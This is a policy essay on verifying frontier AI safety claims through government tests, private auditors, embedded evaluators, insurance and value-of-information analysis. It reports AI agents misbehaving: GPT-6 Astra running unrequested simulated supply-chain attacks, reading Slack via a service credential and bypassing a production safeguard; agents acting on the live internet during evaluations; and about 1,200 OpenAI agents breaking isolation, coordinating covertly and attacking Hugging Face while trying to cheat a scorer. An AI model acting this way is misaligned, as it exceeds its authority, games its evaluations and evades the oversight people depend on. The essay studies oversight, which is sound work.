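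National security agencies are building a classified set of benchmarks, which are standard tasks for comparing models, and a classified threshold that determines which models qualify. Keeping the tests secret has practical advantages. People can learn how to hack by reading a realistic hacking test. Questions from a public test may also end up in the training data for a developer's next model, which could then score well from memory.

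But secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Outside reviewers could question the limits Anthropic placed on Mythos 5.1 in the RNA task because Anthropic had published them. Nobody outside a small group of officials could do the same for a classified benchmark. Mingyan Liu makes a similar objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under the order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside body with the relevant expertise can catch errors. There are also no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners, so outsiders can't tell whether officials picked them on merit.

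A wider objection is that political leaders could influence the results of government tests. An administration that wanted to help a favoured company, or to beat China to some milestone, could press officials to pass a model. It could also have them fail a model to punish a company that had opposed it. If the tests were classified, the public would be unlikely to notice either kind of interference.

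The executive branch created CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre (now called CAISSI), without a law from Congress. The centre still had no formal authorisation in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so an administration can redirect or close it without a vote. In 2025 the commerce secretary renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft bill that FedScoop describes would give the centre a legal basis, authorise $100 million a year for three years and include evaluating AI systems among its duties. But it would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, so the country would depend more heavily on a centre whose guidelines would still be voluntary.

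The Commerce Department, which houses the centre and would write the rules under Gottheimer's bill, faces questions about its independence. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. The case then moved to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

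Supporters of government testing can reply that political control is part of its purpose. Voters can remove a government that handles these risks badly, but they can't remove the management of OpenAI or Anthropic. This reply is good when the public can see what the tester found, but much weaker when the test is secret.

Some of the problem can also be fixed. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the classified standards. These centres already work with the agencies, have secure premises and don't depend on money from AI developers. Gottheimer's bill would separate the roles a little by having one department write the rules and an agency in another apply them, although both ultimately answer to the president. Publishing each verdict, without the details of the test, would probably do more to discourage interference.

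### A British test of GPT-6 Astra

An evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute published on 28 September 2026 is one of the clearest examples of what a government tester can add. The institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, so that the damage spreads to everyone who installs it. The test took place entirely in simulation, and its targets included maintainers of open-source software, the people who look after code that anyone may use.

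The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

OpenAI had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion about the same two models. In its safety report on Astra, OpenAI said the model was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. The company had run a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often each model seriously misbehaved. Astra was flagged 34 times and Sol 73 times, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis by the software security company Socket.

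Both results could be correct. OpenAI measured behaviour in its employees' everyday work, where serious misconduct was rare for both models. Astra's 34 flags amount to about 6 in every 10,000 tasks. The institute looked specifically for one kind of attack. A model might behave better than its predecessor in most everyday work and still be more dangerous when it has an opportunity to attack. Astra is also more capable than Sol, so some of the rise in completed attacks may be due to greater skill rather than greater readiness to attack.

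OpenAI disclosed some of the unwelcome evidence. Astra's flagged cases included using a service credential to read Slack messages and altering a script to bypass a production safeguard, and Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did. OpenAI also warned that evaluation awareness limits what its results can show. But a regulator who read only the company's main conclusion would have thought that the risk of a model exceeding its authority had fallen. The institute found good reason to doubt that by investigating a new question, whereas repeating OpenAI's simulation would probably have confirmed the company's conclusion.

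It is less clear what a regulator should have done with the finding. The institute switched the classifiers off to see what the model itself would do, whereas the public uses Astra with safeguards on. However, a classifier designed to block harmful requests might not stop an attack that no user requested. The institute also published 25 days after OpenAI began the release, and could not have blocked it anyway.

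The institute could run the test only because OpenAI cooperated. The other main objection to government testing as it works now is that a tester that depends on companies for access may soften its findings to keep that access. The Astra evaluation is some evidence against this, because the institute published a result that embarrassed a company whose cooperation it will need again. But one published case can't show how often testers hold back, and a developer could respond to bad publicity by offering less access next time.

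A legal right of access would remove the risk that a developer refuses to let regulators test its model. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA this right, and EU law already gives it to the European Commission. Regulators would still need the developer's expertise, and Stein and colleagues suggest that a public testing team might include senior people from the company. Such a team would probably elicit more from the model, but the developer would then have some influence over an evaluation that is supposed to check it.

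Government testers can also cause harm. During what it called a routine cyber evaluation, the UK AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

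OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar failures, so this is little reason to leave testing to developers. But the institute acknowledged on 1 October that it still had work to do on the security of its evaluations, while supporters of government testing often assume that the state can handle dangerous models more safely than anyone else. A law requiring tests of every frontier model would mean many more runs like these, often with safeguards switched off.

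## The case for private evaluators

A government without enough testers of its own can rely on private ones. Supporters argue that a regulator can accept a developer's claim once a qualified outsider has checked it, much as investors rely on a company's audited accounts. The regulator would then need only enough staff to decide who is qualified and to follow up when an evaluator finds a problem.

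Private evaluators have some advantages over a government laboratory. They can hire outside civil-service pay scales, work with developers in several countries and continue their work when an election changes the government's priorities. Some already have years of experience. METR, for example, has been testing frontier models since GPT-4 in March 2023. Private evaluators can also decline to vouch for a model. In February 2026 Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, its list of evaluations.

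But financial auditors follow common standards and have a legal right to see a company's books, whereas AI evaluators usually negotiate their access with each developer. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Before relying on an outside evaluation, a regulator therefore needs to know what the evaluator saw and was free to say.

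### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. If that information was accurate, a reader can conclude that the system behaved in the auditor's tests as reported.

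At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. This gives readers some confidence in how the company runs its models, as well as in the models themselves. An AAL-2 audit might have caught Anthropic's lapse with its bioweapon classifiers, which an AAL-1 audit of the model would almost certainly have missed.

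An AAL-3 audit would rely even less on the company's assurances and cover its systems and processes more fully. AAL-4 is the only level at which a reader could conclude that the company had not deceived the auditor about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

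A regulator that accepts audited claims today therefore still trusts the developer not to attempt serious deception. An audit can lower the report error rate, π, by catching careless or overconfident reports, but a company determined to hide something might succeed even at AAL-2.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

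Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if governments adopted the proposal. That is a reason for some caution, though the paper's admission that half the scale is out of reach suggests that it is not simply promoting their services.

### What the new rules require

Illinois is the only one of the three American states with frontier AI laws that requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large. The law sets requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and published report. DLA Piper (2026) adds that the auditor must get all the materials it needs and follow the developer's security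 and confidentiality rules.

However, the audit covers only whether the developer complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. For Opus 5.5, that might mean checking that Anthropic ran the tests its framework promises and followed its own procedure in reaching a verdict on CB-2. An auditor could approve all of this without testing the model, and the verdict could still be wrong. Illinois also lets the developer pick the auditor, subject to independence criteria that cover financial ties, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

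New York City's experience shows why it matters what an audit covers. In 2021 the city passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group.

California has concentrated on who is qualified to audit. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how these organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. A California State Assembly analysis says that under an earlier version of the bill, a state agency would have designated auditors with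 demonstrated expertise, who could also have assessed systems against an "advanced safety standard". The two laws seem designed to create a supply of vetted auditors rather than to make frontier developers hire them.

The draft Great American AI Act in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee verification organisations, and would require large developers to retain them for audits, according to DLA Piper. Licensing could deter lenient auditing, because a lenient auditor could lose its licence, and with it its whole business. But if each developer still chose its own auditor from those licensed, auditors would still compete to please developers.

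The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring actual tests. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), developers that sign the code must ensure that qualified, independent external evaluators test their models under the conditions in one of its appendices.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker than any of these laws because companies can ignore it without legal penalty. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has still had some effect. OpenAI cited its commitments under the Accord when it announced agreements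 with four outside assessors in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Putting evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators test a model over an internet connection shortly before release. They can't see how the company monitors its agents or what those agents may do on its internal systems, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access similar to its staff's.

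Under the proposal, evaluators would examine, at a minimum, how the developer monitors its internal agents, what security controls and permissions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned. They would have access to the relevant systems, documents, and people, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. They would work continuously so that they could track changes and check whether the developer had fixed earlier problems.

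The evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked, and the evaluators would say whether any removal mattered to their conclusions. If the developer left serious concerns unresolved, the evaluators would take them to its board or another oversight body. As the practice matured, they would take the worst cases to a government body if the developer's own governance had failed.

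A trial at Anthropic in March 2026 suggests this kind of access is useful. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the company's systems for monitoring agents and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. A longer assessment by a larger team might find more, but it would also expose more trade secrets and take more of the developer's time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they take off the premises and making them wait before they join a competitor.

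They also point out that on-site inspection is normal in nuclear power, banking and meat production. However, the laws they cite give this access to public inspectors. The comparison shows that inspectors can work inside a company without ruining it, but it supports embedding government staff at least as well as private ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded in September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access".

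### Six days at OpenAI

Altman made this promise after outsiders had already worked inside OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible, and many agents were looking for ways to cheat. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. The investigators based these findings on the agents' own messages and reasoning rather than on the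 company's account.

OpenAI had planned for the team to spend two days on its premises, starting on the evening of 29 July. It then invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, which covered the agents that had used the main message board. The team traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts to check that little was missing.

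The additional visits led Wijk and colleagues to expand and revise their report significantly. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have published a thinner account based on evidence the company had selected. They praise OpenAI for being forthcoming, and it does seem to have been. But a regulator can't count on the next company to be as forthcoming, and these investigators had no right to insist on it.

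OpenAI also limited what the team could investigate. It set the period as 26 June to 13 July, although by its own account agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July. The team agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They did not examine how well the company's safeguards worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. A regulator deciding whether to let OpenAI carry on would probably care most about those three issues.

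The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, one of the models involved in the incident.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information outside the scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The investigators state that, unless they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

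Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with developers. They say that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the concern that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, though they stand by their conclusions. Their account confirms that dependence on access can affect a report even when the evaluators are unpaid and trying to be fair.

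METR and Redwood worked under tighter terms in a separate review of OpenAI's system for monitoring agents, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

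### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026, the day California sued the company over the attack. The table draws on ITPro's report and on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that quotes the terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A broader review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope. |
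| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027. It can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. |

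All four have relevant skills, and some of this work could reveal problems OpenAI missed. But the company kept considerable control over each assessment.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to agree to the scope and conceded in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. This omission matters because California alleges that OpenAI broke those policies before the Hugging Face attack. None of the agreements appears to cover biological or chemical weapons either.

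In many cases, each member of the assessment team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can choose which employees the team interviews, Mother Jones reports. Apollo may suggest people to interview. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story on WXPR. An employee who wanted to warn the assessors about a hidden result would therefore have to do so with the company's knowledge.

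Recent dismissals may make employees even more reluctant. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with an outside group. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the investigators, says the new terms show that OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. As a former employee in a dispute with the company, he is not a neutral witness, but the terms support his complaint.

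Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says nobody from the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it would look bad.

The publication rules are better than those for the summer's monitoring review. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

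In reply to the criticism, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of a pilot, which OpenAI was not legally required to run. But a regulator should not treat the resulting reports as independent evaluations, because OpenAI helped decide what the evaluators would look at.

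### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Critics say that a company should never pick its own examiner. The best evidence for this view comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013).

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Economists worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

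Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. In the reformed group, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditing firms that worked in both groups reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement came from the rules and not from hiring better people.

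Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The average effect was modest, but it shows that honest audits can change companies' behavior as well as the reports regulators receive.

These results are a serious warning about laws like SB 315, under which the developer hires the auditor. They apply less directly to METR, which takes no money for its evaluations and has published findings that embarrassed developers. Gujarat's auditors were cheap commercial firms that would lose customers if they reported the truth. An AI evaluator has more reputation to protect, but it can still lose access to models, and OpenAI's terms give the company control over that access.

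The reform changed several things at once, so the trial can't show exactly how much each one contributed. Some of these changes would be fairly easy to copy for AI. A regulator could assign evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on developers, much as New York's new office will charge developers for its own costs. As with government testing, evaluators would need a legal right of access.

Assigning evaluators at random is harder when few organisations can test for a particular danger. Gujarat had enough auditors to do this, but a regulator checking a claim about novel biological weapons might find only two or three suitable teams. It would also have to vet them, because a weak tester can do damage. ITPro has reported that misconfigurations by Irregular, a private testing firm, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even with only three teams, though, a regulator could choose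 one without asking the developer.

Repeated measurements were probably important in Gujarat because auditors knew they might be caught lying. A second team could similarly check a fixed AI test, such as the RNA task that Anthropic used for CB-2, by rerunning part of it under the same conditions. Expert red teaming is harder to check this way. Two panels of biologists may honestly disagree about how much a model helped them, so a difference between their scores would not prove that either had cheated. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder still, because nobody has a reliable measurement of a model's true danger to compare their reports with.

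Brundage and colleagues recommend other protections, including public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want auditors to be inspected by a body modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. Disclosure would be useful even where no money changes hands. According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before appointing it as an assessor. Goodfire reportedly declined, but readers of its findings should know about the offer.

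### Letting insurers choose the examiner

Insurance is another way to take the choice of examiner away from the developer. If the law made developers liable for harm and required them to insure against it, insurers would have to pay for accidents, so they would want an accurate evaluation before setting a premium. A developer with better safeguards could pay less. The regulator would not have to decide how dangerous each model was. American boiler insurers have inspected the boilers they cover since the nineteenth century, largely because they too have to pay for accidents.

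Insurance deserves more attention from people designing audit laws, because it gives insurers, and not just the regulator, a reason to find out how risky a model really is: their own money is at stake. It could work well for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where the victim is identifiable and the losses are large but not ruinous. Insurers would also gather evidence about which safeguards prevent claims.

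Relying on insurers works much less well for the harms that worry regulators most. No insurer could pay for a severe epidemic, and because its losses would stop at the policy limit, an insurer would have little reason to investigate dangers that could cause damage beyond that limit. It would also have few past claims for setting a price. Some insurers have asked regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies altogether, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle these requests quickly.

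An insurer competing for customers might also skimp on evaluation, particularly if it thought an accident was unlikely in the next year. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance up to a fixed amount, such as $1 billion, the threshold for property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Insurers would then have good reason to examine the risk of accidents of that size, but a regulator would still need its own evidence about novel weapons.

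## Testing when the result could change the decision

Gathering evidence about novel weapons is expensive and delays safe models along with dangerous ones. A regulator might therefore test a model only when the result could change its decision and a better decision would be worth the expense and delay. This would take far fewer testers than evaluating every frontier model.

The method comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out much of the mathematics in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The main step is to ask, before paying for a test, what one would do after each possible result, because the test is not worth paying for if the answer is always the same.

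### Calculating the value of a test

Suppose a regulator receives a reassuring report and must either allow the model's release or hold the model back. Let L be the average loss if a dangerous model is released. Let D be the loss from holding back any model, dangerous or safe, until the developer has dealt with the regulator's concerns. D includes the benefits users miss and the revenue the developer loses. For simplicity, assume that holding back a dangerous model prevents all of L.

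L is an average because a dangerous model might never cause a disaster. For example, if releasing one created a 1% chance of an epidemic costing $500 billion, L would be $5 billion.

Without a test, releasing the model costs πL on average, since π is the probability that the reassuring report is wrong. Holding it costs D. A regulator that wants the lowest expected cost picks the cheaper option, so its expected cost is:

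min(πL, D)

If the regulator tests the model and follows the result, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Alarm: the regulator holds the model | No alarm: the regulator allows release |
|---|---|---|
| Model is dangerous | Probability πs, cost D | Probability π(1 − s), cost L |
| Model is safe enough | Probability (1 − π)f, cost D | Probability (1 − π)(1 − f), no cost |

Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives the expected cost with a test:

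π[sD + (1 − s)L] + (1 − π)fD

The value of the test is the amount by which it lowers the expected cost:

V = min(πL, D) − π[sD + (1 − s)L] − (1 − π)fD

When the regulator would otherwise have released the model, this simplifies to:

V = πs(L − D) − (1 − π)fD

The first term is the gain from catching dangerous models, and the second is the loss from holding back safe ones by mistake. If V is negative, the test is worth nothing because the regulator would do better to ignore it.

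### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, a model has an L of $5 billion and a D of $300 million. The available test has a sensitivity, s, of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate, f, of 0.05, and the regulator thinks there is a 2% chance that the developer's report is wrong.

Without a test, releasing the model costs $100 million on average (2% of $5 billion) and holding it costs $300 million, so the regulator releases it. With the test, the expected cost falls to about $49 million. Dangerous models account for $34.2 million of that, mostly because the test misses some of them, and false alarms account for the other $14.7 million. The test is therefore worth about $51 million. A perfect test, which caught every dangerous model and raised no false alarms, would be worth $94 million, so the regulator could not justify spending more than that on any test of this model.

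The regulator must then subtract the cost of the test. If running the test and delaying the release cost a total of $35 million, the net benefit is about $16 million. This figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Value of the test, before its cost |
|---|---|
| None | $51 million |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.4 | $23 million |
| False-alarm rate rises to 0.15 | $22 million |
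| Holding the model averts only half of L | $16 million |
| π is 0.3% | Nothing |
| π is 6% | $183 million |
| π is 20% | Nothing |

The test is not worth running at a sensitivity of 0.4. It would need a sensitivity of at least about 0.53. An evaluator with too little time or access could easily fall below that, so a regulator that cannot get good access may be right not to test.

The row on holding the model matters when several companies are at a similar stage of development, because holding one model prevents much less harm if a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous one. A regulator that can hold both models can prevent far more harm with the same test.

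The formula also works for cheaper checks. Suppose having experts re-read the developer's evidence costs $1 million and catches 30% of dangerous errors, with the same false-alarm rate. This review would be worth about $13.5 million, for a net gain of $12.5 million. That is not far below the net gain from the full test, and the review would need far fewer people. A regulator short of testers might reasonably re-read many reports and test only a few models.

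### When a test is worth nothing

If a test costs $35 million, the regulator in the example should test only if π is between about 1.5% and 14.7%. Below that range, the regulator trusts the developer enough that it has little to gain from checking. Above it, the regulator distrusts the report so much that it should hold the model without testing.

When π is only 0.3%, a model that sets off an alarm still has only about a 4% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it would cost about $202 million on average, less than the $300 million cost of holding it, so a sensible regulator would release the model whatever the test found. When π is 20%, a model that passes still has about a 7% chance of being dangerous, and the regulator should hold it anyway.

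The size of the possible disaster can have the same effect. Suppose the chance of a $500 billion epidemic after releasing a dangerous model were 10% instead of 1%, so that L was $50 billion. Even with π at 2%, the regulator should then hold a model that had passed the test. To be worth its $35 million cost, the test would need a sensitivity of at least about 0.75 instead of 0.7. For the most serious dangers, then, a slight improvement may turn a mediocre test from useless to well worth having.

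A test can also be worthless because the regulator has no power to act on the result. California's and New York's offices cannot block a release, even on the basis of a perfect test. A result is also of no use if it arrives too late or if the government would ignore it for political reasons.

But other people may act on a result when the regulator can't. The UK AI Security Institute had no power to stop GPT-6 Astra, yet its finding about unrequested supply-chain attacks could still influence OpenAI, its customers and other governments. A test may also help the regulator judge how far to trust the developer's next report. A regulator that considers only its current decision will therefore undervalue some tests, especially early ones that help it understand a developer or a new kind of danger.

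### Choosing toxicity tests at the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used this method to choose between real tests. It has to judge the safety of many chemicals with little toxicity data. The traditional approach is to expose rats or mice to the chemical for two years and then carry out a long official assessment.

In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty, duration, and cost of chemical toxicity testing* (2022), Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, some of them EPA scientists, developed a way to compare this approach with quicker ones. Raiffa and Schlaifer had shown how to value a test by the uncertainty it removes. Hagiwara and colleagues also subtracted the value lost while the regulator waits for the result. People remain exposed to a harmful chemical during that time, so a precise result that takes years may prevent less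 illness than a rough one that arrives soon.

In two illustrative cases of chemical testing, speed had a large effect on a test's value, even when the faster test removed less uncertainty. Cheaper tests also let the agency examine more chemicals with the same budget.

In 2024 the EPA applied the framework to a new kind of assessment that measures changes in rats' gene activity after five days of exposure. It concluded that this quicker assessment was more valuable than the traditional one in most of the scenarios it modelled.

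For AI, the comparison works best when a model is already on the market, because the public is exposed to its risks while the evaluators work. A good test in two weeks may well then be better than an excellent one in six months. Before release, a slow test instead delays the model's benefits, and nobody outside the developer is exposed unless the model escapes or someone steals it.

The EPA also had a large advantage over an AI regulator, because toxicologists have decades of animal studies they can use to estimate how much a quick test's result is likely to differ from a slow one's. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier models, so an AI regulator can use the EPA's method, but its estimates will be less certain.

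### A two-stage rule for releasing AI

Making developers pay for all the harm they cause may not be enough to get them to do this calculation themselves and test whenever it is worthwhile. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) explain why in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A developer can be more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its model will do, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic it is.

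In the example above, suppose a law made the developer bear all of L, but the developer put the chance of a dangerous mistake at 0.5% instead of 2%. By its own estimate, the test would be worth only about $1.5 million. The developer would refuse to spend $35 million on it and would release the model, even though it expected to pay for any disaster.

Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer that can release its model to some or all of the population in one period, then expand the release or withdraw the model in the next. Users pay for the model, but its use harms other people. A limited release, or beta test, may reveal how serious the harm is. Guerreiro and colleagues also count red teaming as beta testing.

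The chance of learning something from the beta test is (μ₁/κ)^α, where μ₁ is the number of people in the test, κ is the number needed to be sure of learning something, and α describes how quickly information accumulates. If α is 0.5, testing on a quarter of κ gives a 50% chance of learning something. The regulator has to expose enough people to learn something without harming more of them than the knowledge is worth.

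Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxing developers for harm after it happens does not give them the right incentives, either when they experiment or when they decide on full release. Taxing them in advance for expected harm can correct the decision about full release, but may lead to too much experimentation first. The paper proposes that the regulator make both decisions instead. In the first stage, the regulator either approves the model for release or requires a beta test and sets its size. In the second, it uses the test results to decide whether to allow full release or order the model withdrawn. In the paper's economic model, this rule achieves the best possible result for society.

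Similar rules already exist in other industries. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015 where firms try new financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach, as Guerreiro and colleagues point out. Governments have also limited trials of self-driving vehicles to particular areas.

The economic argument against relying on liability alone is persuasive, and it applies even if the developer is honest. But it depends on the regulator's estimate of the risk being the right one to use. If the developer is better informed rather than just optimistic, overruling the developer could make the decision worse.

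The two-stage rule also depends on being able to reverse a release, and nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. A beta test is also a poor way to learn about weapons risks, because a single malicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Admitting only vetted users would reduce that danger but reveal little about how a malicious person would use the model. Expert red teaming in a secure setting is a much better first stage for novel weapons.

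### What to do when the odds are unknown

All this seems to require numbers that no regulator has. Estimates of L are probably even worse than those of π, because the kind of disaster regulators fear has not happened.

This objection is partly mistaken, because for a single decision the regulator needs only its average estimate of π. If it thinks π is equally likely to be 0% or 4%, it should act as if π were 2%. The harder problem is that well-informed people have very different averages. An executive at Anthropic and a critic of the company could both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether to test Opus 5.5.

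Break-even analysis can sometimes settle such disputes. The regulator works out how high or low π would have to be for the decision to change, instead of estimating π itself. In the example, the test is worth its cost if π is between 1.5% and 14.7%, so someone who thinks π is 3% and someone who thinks it is 10% both favour the test and don't need to resolve their disagreement. The regulator can do the same for L. With π at 2%, the test is worth its cost if L is between about $3.9 billion and $41 billion.

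These ranges also help expose weak reasoning. An official who wants to release a model without testing it would have to argue that π was below 1.5%, that a disaster would cause smaller losses than in the example, or that the test would be less effective or more expensive. Each of these claims can be checked against evidence. But when the plausible values of π and L fall on both sides of the break-even points, the analysis only identifies the disputed estimates, without settling whether to test.

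*Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) studies a regulator that knows only what kinds of product it might face, not how likely each kind is. The regulator expects politicians and the public to judge its decision once the product's true quality is known, so it tries to keep its largest possible regret small. Regret is the gap between the actual outcome and the outcome the best decision would have produced.

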